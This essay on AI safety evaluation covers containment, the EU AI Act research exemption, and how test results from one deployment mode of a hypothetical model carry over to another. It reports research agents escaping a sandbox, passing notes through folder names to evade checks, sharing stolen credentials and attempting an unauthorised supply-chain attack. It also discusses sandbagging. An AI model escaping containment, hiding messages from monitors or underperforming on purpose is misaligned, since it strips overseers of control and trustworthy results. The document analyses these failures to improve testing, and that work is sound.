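### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

By contrast, Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development until the provider places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. If Lathe's maker tests a new model in a sealed environment before release, the Act therefore sets no standard for that environment.

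Other EU law, including data protection rules, still applies to testing covered by the exclusion, and national criminal and civil law still governs a break-in at another company. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. Trying out a recruitment tool on real applicants plainly fits that definition. A hacking test with an open internet connection fits less well, because breaking into systems is not the model's intended purpose. If agents escape from a laboratory test by accident, the provider could argue that it never meant to test in the real world.

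The exclusion also covers only what happens before release, so later tests of a model already on the EU market, as GPT-5.6 may have been in July, fall outside it. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development, and to report serious incidents. These duties are harder to apply to OpenAI's research model than to a released one, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A model that is never put on the market could therefore stay outside the Act permanently, however capable it is.

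### Whether containment spoils the test

Stricter containment can make a test less realistic. A real attacker can look things up, download tools and write to people. If an agent can do none of this, the test may understate its capabilities, and the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. A model that detects an artificial environment may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

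For some tests, though, internet access makes the result less accurate. ExploitGym is meant to show whether a model can find and use a vulnerability by itself, but an agent that copies the answer from a website gets the same score as one that solves the problem. Suppose Lathe solves 40 of 100 tasks in a sealed environment and 55 with internet access. If 10 of the 15 additional solutions were copied from published ones, the open test overstates Lathe's skill at new problems by 10 points, and the sealed test understates it by 5.

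Testers can give agents much of what they need from the internet in a safer way. AISI granted access so that agents could download tools, but a gateway limited to a short list of permitted sites could have supplied them. Testers can simulate the rest. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach victims through software they trust. The agent in AISI's July test had tried one against a real project, and the simulations let AISI study much the same behaviour without exposing a real maintainer to it.

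A simulation can't supply everything these tests need. Testing whether an agent can deceive people requires human participants, who can consent beforehand. Some attacks may depend on irregularities in real networks that a copy leaves out. For those, Lathe's maker could run the sealed version first, then open individual connections only for the tasks that failed without them. A named person would approve each connection, and another could end the run. The maker would learn nearly as much as from an open test, and would know which outside systems Lathe could reach in every run.

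## When a result from one mode supports a claim about another

After a sealed hacking test, Lathe's maker has a result from a configuration that no customer uses. It will want to use that result to decide how safe the chat product is, just as it will want to apply the chat product's results to the programming interface. Testing every configuration from scratch would cost too much, so developers usually rely on an argument like this:

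1. The system was acceptably safe in configuration A.
2. Configuration B differs from A only in known respects.
3. Those respects do not affect the hazard or the safeguards.

Therefore, the system is acceptably safe in configuration B.

Companies already reason this way from one model to another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of industry practice, describes two ways to judge a new model safe by comparing it with an earlier one. The new model can be less capable than one that developers judged safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one that specific safeguards made safe, as long as the developer implements those safeguards in a similar way.

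Lathe judged its main model safe with a blocking classifier in place. Its fallback model is older and less capable, but it has no classifier. Lower capability would therefore establish the fallback's safety only if the main model were also safe without the classifier.

### A repair that lasted a day

Agents got onto the internet through OpenAI's internal package service a day after OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July 2026. OpenAI had some reason to think the test environment was safe when it restarted the tests. It had blocked the weaknesses it had found in the service, restricted the requests that agents could send there, and removed a shared password from new research jobs.

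OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, which is weaker evidence than it may have seemed at the time. The agents had also changed. OpenAI had trained the research model while the service offered an unintended message board and a way onto the internet. Earlier agents had left one another notes in files, but on 8 July the research model's agents began writing notes in folder names, which a check for suspicious files would have missed.

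The first premise can also go out of date. If Lathe's maker tested the chat product in March and has since changed the product's prompt and tools, it can't use the March result to argue that the programming interface is safe by comparison.

### A difference that nobody had listed

OpenAI's agents could all leave messages in the package service, so a result for one agent did not necessarily apply to a thousand running together. If the agents had been separate, running a thousand of them would have been like running one a thousand times, and the result would have applied. OpenAI's incident leaders had missed the importance of the messages, so a list of differences between one agent and a thousand would probably have omitted the most important difference, which was that the agents could communicate.

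On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in later evaluations could pick them up. Suppose an agent working alone finds a useful password in 1 of 500 runs. In 1,000 separate runs, about two agents would find one. If the agents share what they find, every agent that reads the board after the first discovery gets the password too. Tests of isolated agents could therefore measure the rate of discovery correctly and still badly underestimate what the group can do.

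Comparing the recorded settings of two configurations might not reveal this. Lathe's logs might show that two sessions have the same network access without showing that both can write to the same folder. The company would also need a list of everything that more than one session can change, such as caches, package stores and memory files.

### A known difference that looks harmless

Any reasonable list of differences between modes would include the harness and the system prompt. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with a production harness and system prompt reduced this tendency to less than 1% of its baseline. The baseline used the shorter, more generic kind of prompt that OpenAI gives research models in tests.

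OpenAI describes the result twice, first naming the Codex harness and then the ChatGPT harness, for which it reports a drop of "over 100x". The two figures are equivalent, so they may come from one experiment that OpenAI labelled inconsistently or from two experiments with similar results. Both times, OpenAI says the tendency "can" drop this far, which leaves the average drop unclear. It does not give the baseline rate or the number of runs alongside the result, and no outside check of the comparison is known.

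A hundredfold drop can also leave a serious problem. If agents compromised outside systems in 40% of the baseline runs, they would still do so in 40 of every 10,000 runs of the same tasks (0.4%).

OpenAI presents the comparison as evidence that its products are safer than the setup in the July test, and it is. It is also a strong reason not to apply a product's results to a mode that lacks the product's prompt and harness. Lathe's programming interface and debugging sessions run without the company's system prompt. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so its figure doesn't show how much each change contributed. Lathe's maker could find out by testing all four combinations of old and new prompts and harnesses.

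Even small differences between modes can matter. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers report on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. The agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as request timeouts, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. An engineer who ranks differences between modes by intuition could therefore get the order wrong.

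Differences in monitoring may also affect behaviour. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a model that complies under one form of oversight may not comply under another with different tools, incentives or monitoring. They rely partly on experiments that put models under artificial pressure, and accept that these do not show how common the problem is in deployment. A developer who claims that monitoring does not affect a model's behaviour still needs some evidence.

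### Testing the least restricted version

A developer could avoid many of these comparisons by testing the version with the fewest restrictions, since its result would set an upper limit for every mode. If Lathe can't break into a certain kind of server with its classifier off, its refusals removed and every tool available, it shouldn't be able to do so in a more restricted mode.

Government testers often work with such versions. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The same argument applies to Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's two configurations of one model. If Mythos 5.1 can't do a task with good prompting and the same tools, Fable 5.1 shouldn't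 be able to do it either.

For claims about ability, the argument is sound if the testers bring out what the model can do (elicitation), which includes finding suitable prompts and giving the model enough time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that poor elicitation can lead to serious misestimates of a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a low score reflects a real limit, a refusal or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

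Suppose Lathe solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses the other 30. It might be able to solve anywhere from 40 to 70. Testing a version without refusal training would narrow the range. OpenAI went further in its July test by giving some agents far more reasoning than its products offer, which was a sensible way to look for the upper limit.

The ceiling also doesn't hold if another mode adds something the testers left out. A customer using Lathe's programming interface could connect Lathe to a database of known software weaknesses and raise its score from 40 to 52. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that an ability such as operating a computer may need its own assessment in a new model, even if the model scores lower on standard benchmarks.

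Whether a result from one mode applies to another also depends on how many attempts each allows. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes a single trial from users asking the same thing in hundreds of ways. If Lathe solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, someone who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate measured with one attempt per task is therefore not an upper bound for a mode that allows unlimited retries.

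A model may misbehave more often in another mode than in its unrestricted version. In OpenAI's comparison, the model behaved far worse in the test configuration than with production instructions, but extra instructions can also make a model behave worse, as the retired lines in Grok's prompt did. A test that gives agents impossible tasks and very long reasoning times may also provoke behaviour that is rare in ordinary use. The rate it finds could therefore be too high for one mode and too low for another.

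A test with the safeguards off doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. Suppose two companies sell the same model. One company's classifier misses 1 in 100 harmful requests, and the other's misses 1 in 5. The unrestricted model gets the same score in both companies' tests, but 20 times as many harmful requests reach it at the second company.

| Claim about another mode | Evidence from the least restricted version | Further evidence needed |
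|---|---|---|
| Lathe is unable to do this | Strong, if elicitation was good | A check that the mode adds no tools or attempts |
| Lathe rarely tries to do this | Weak | Tests with that mode's prompt, tools and tasks |
| The safeguards would stop it | None | Attacks on the safeguards while they are on |

Existing guidance is mostly about ability. The document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely models are to behave in certain ways. The Frontier Model Forum likewise defers model alignment and the effectiveness of new safeguards to other work. A developer can follow both documents and still have little evidence about how a model behaves in its less common modes.

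### How many sessions each mode needs

If no convincing argument connects two modes, the developer has to test both. Suppose Lathe's maker runs 3,000 test sessions across its four modes in proportion to their use and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

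| Mode | Test sessions | Approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Main chat | 2,700 | 0.11% |
| Programming interface | 210 | 1.4% |
| Fallback | 60 | 5% |
| Debugging | 30 | 10% |

The company can claim, with 95% confidence, that Lathe fails in at most about 1 in 1,000 sessions of its usual mix. For a customer who uses only the programming interface, the bound is about 1 in 70. For debugging, the test can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10. The true rates may be far lower, but 30 sessions are too few to show it.

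A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 sessions in each mode, or 12,000 in total. If the company kept sampling in proportion to use, it would need 300,000 sessions to include 3,000 from debugging. Each of the four bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so to be 95% confident that all four hold at once, the company would need about 4,400 clean sessions in each mode, or roughly 17,500 in total.

One failure in 3,000 sessions raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The bounds in the table hold only if the company's graders catch every failure. If they miss a third, every bound rises by half. The sessions must also resemble real ones, so the 60 fallback sessions should come from the kind of traffic that triggers the fallback.

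The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the evidence OpenAI's comparison requires. If its baseline rate were 20%, a drop to less than 1% of that would mean a rate below 0.2%. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take at least 1,500 runs with the production harness, all without a failure. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, so this would mean running the whole set nearly twice.

NIST's AI 800-3 describes generalised linear mixed models, which often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques. NIST tried them on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. Lathe's maker could use a mixed model to pool data from its four modes and get more precise estimates for the rare ones. But the extra precision would come from assuming that the modes have something in common, which is part of what the company needs to find out.

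### When testing every mode costs too much

Twelve thousand sessions is a lot of testing for a small company. A session may last hours, someone has to check the graders' work, and the company may change the model again next month. Three-quarters of the sessions would go to modes that make up only 10% of Lathe's use. This much work is a fair objection to testing every mode equally, which is also seldom the best use of a fixed budget.

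The company can instead rank modes by how much people use them and how much harm a failure would do. Suppose customers and staff run a million sessions a month, and the company finds no failures in 3,000 tests divided among the modes in proportion to use. The upper bound in each mode is then 1,000 failures a month, which is 0.11% of 900,000 main chat sessions, for example, or 10% of 10,000 debugging sessions. That balance would be reasonable if every failure did equal harm, but a failure in debugging could do more because Lathe can reach the internet and run commands without approval there.

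Suppose the company judges a failure in debugging to be 40 times as harmful as one in the main chat product. It gives the fallback model a weight of 3 and the programming interface a weight of 2. It then divides the same 3,000 sessions according to each mode's share of use multiplied by its weight:

| Mode | Share × weight | Test sessions | Upper bound on the rate | Upper bound on failures a month |
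|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main chat | 90 × 1 = 90 | 1,800 | 0.17% | 1,500 |
| Programming interface | 7 × 2 = 14 | 280 | 1.1% | 750 |
| Fallback | 2 × 3 = 6 | 120 | 2.5% | 500 |
| Debugging | 1 × 40 = 40 | 800 | 0.38% | 38 |

The bound for debugging falls from 1,000 failures a month to 38, while the bound for main chat rises by half. The weights are guesses, and a team rushing to release the product may guess low. However, the result doesn't depend on exact weights. If the company halved the weight for debugging, that mode would still get about 460 sessions instead of 30.

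Testing only the differences between two modes can also save work. Lathe's maker could run the same 1,000 difficult tasks in the chat product and through the programming interface. It would have to score both the same way, as the International Network recommends for any comparison of outputs. Suppose that in 14 tasks only one mode produces a harmful result, and that in 12 of these it is the programming interface. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The company would then know it can't simply reuse the chat product's results. If it found no difference, it could reuse them with more confidence for common failures, but 1,000 tasks would be too few to learn much about very rare ones.

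The company can also reduce the number of modes that need testing. If it removed the fallback model and asked customers to wait during busy periods, testing would take 9,000 sessions instead of 12,000. Up to 20,000 customer sessions a month would then be delayed, and any that were halfway through a job would need a safe way to stop. That may be worthwhile for a coding assistant but not for a service people depend on in an emergency.

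Debugging is harder to remove, but the company could restrict it to a safer configuration. If engineers always replayed failures in a sandbox with no network access, Lathe might still delete files, but only copies. The company would then have to test the restrictions, which can be simpler than estimating how often a model misbehaves. For example, a tester could try to reach an outside address or open a session with expired permissions. The October guidance from US agencies, as The Vanguard USA describes it, recommends that both people and AI systems attack such controls before an organisation relies on them. It also recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. With a fresh machine for every session, Lathe would have fewer places to leave notes for a later session.

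OpenAI relied on a network lock in July, so a lock that has passed a test isn't proof of safety. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break their most important protections. This adds to the cost, though one lock can protect many configurations at once.

A time limit reduces failures by reducing use. Suppose Lathe's engineers had to request debugging access for a specific fault, and the access expired after an hour. If this cut debugging from 10,000 sessions a month to 500, the original bound of 10% would mean at most 50 failures a month instead of 1,000, without any new tests. Each remaining session would be as risky as before, unless the limit also made it shorter. If the rules became too inconvenient, engineers might replay failures on their own laptops, in a mode that the company neither tests nor logs.

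### What evaluators should report about the configuration

Outsiders can check whether a result from one mode supports a claim about another only if they know which configuration the developer tested. On 30 January 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and preliminary, and CAISI took comments until 31 March. The International Network's own document, published in July, still linked to the January draft. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name ExecutiveGov used in October.

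DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in French, reports that the draft emphasises recording settings such as reasoning effort and temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It also describes fixed budgets, such as 500,000 weighted tokens (pieces of text) for everything an agent reads and writes. According to the Princeton researchers, CAISI wants evaluators to document their test settings and qualify their claims. CAISI also warns that prompt format and the test environment can change results in ways the statistical analysis may not account for.

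ISED similarly recommends that evaluations of all kinds report the version of the model or system, the prompts and any other settings that could affect the result. It also recommends describing the context of use well enough for readers to judge how far the result generalises. Its examples of settings do not include safeguards, permissions, monitoring or network access, although the general wording covers them. Lathe's modes differ most in those settings, so an evaluator who reported only the version, prompt and temperature would leave out much of what a reader needs.

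ISED also recommends confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The interval accounts for the chance that a different set of similar questions would have been easier or harder, but not for a change of mode, so the same model could score far outside it with another harness.

The International Network points out that the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results from test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. A developer that signs the Code therefore needs some version of the argument at the start of this section, with evidence for each premise.

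Many people who use these results are not engineers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer who read that Lathe had no serious failures in 3,000 sessions might reasonably assume the result covered debugging. Lathe's maker could prevent this mistake by publishing the number of sessions for each mode, including the 30 for debugging.
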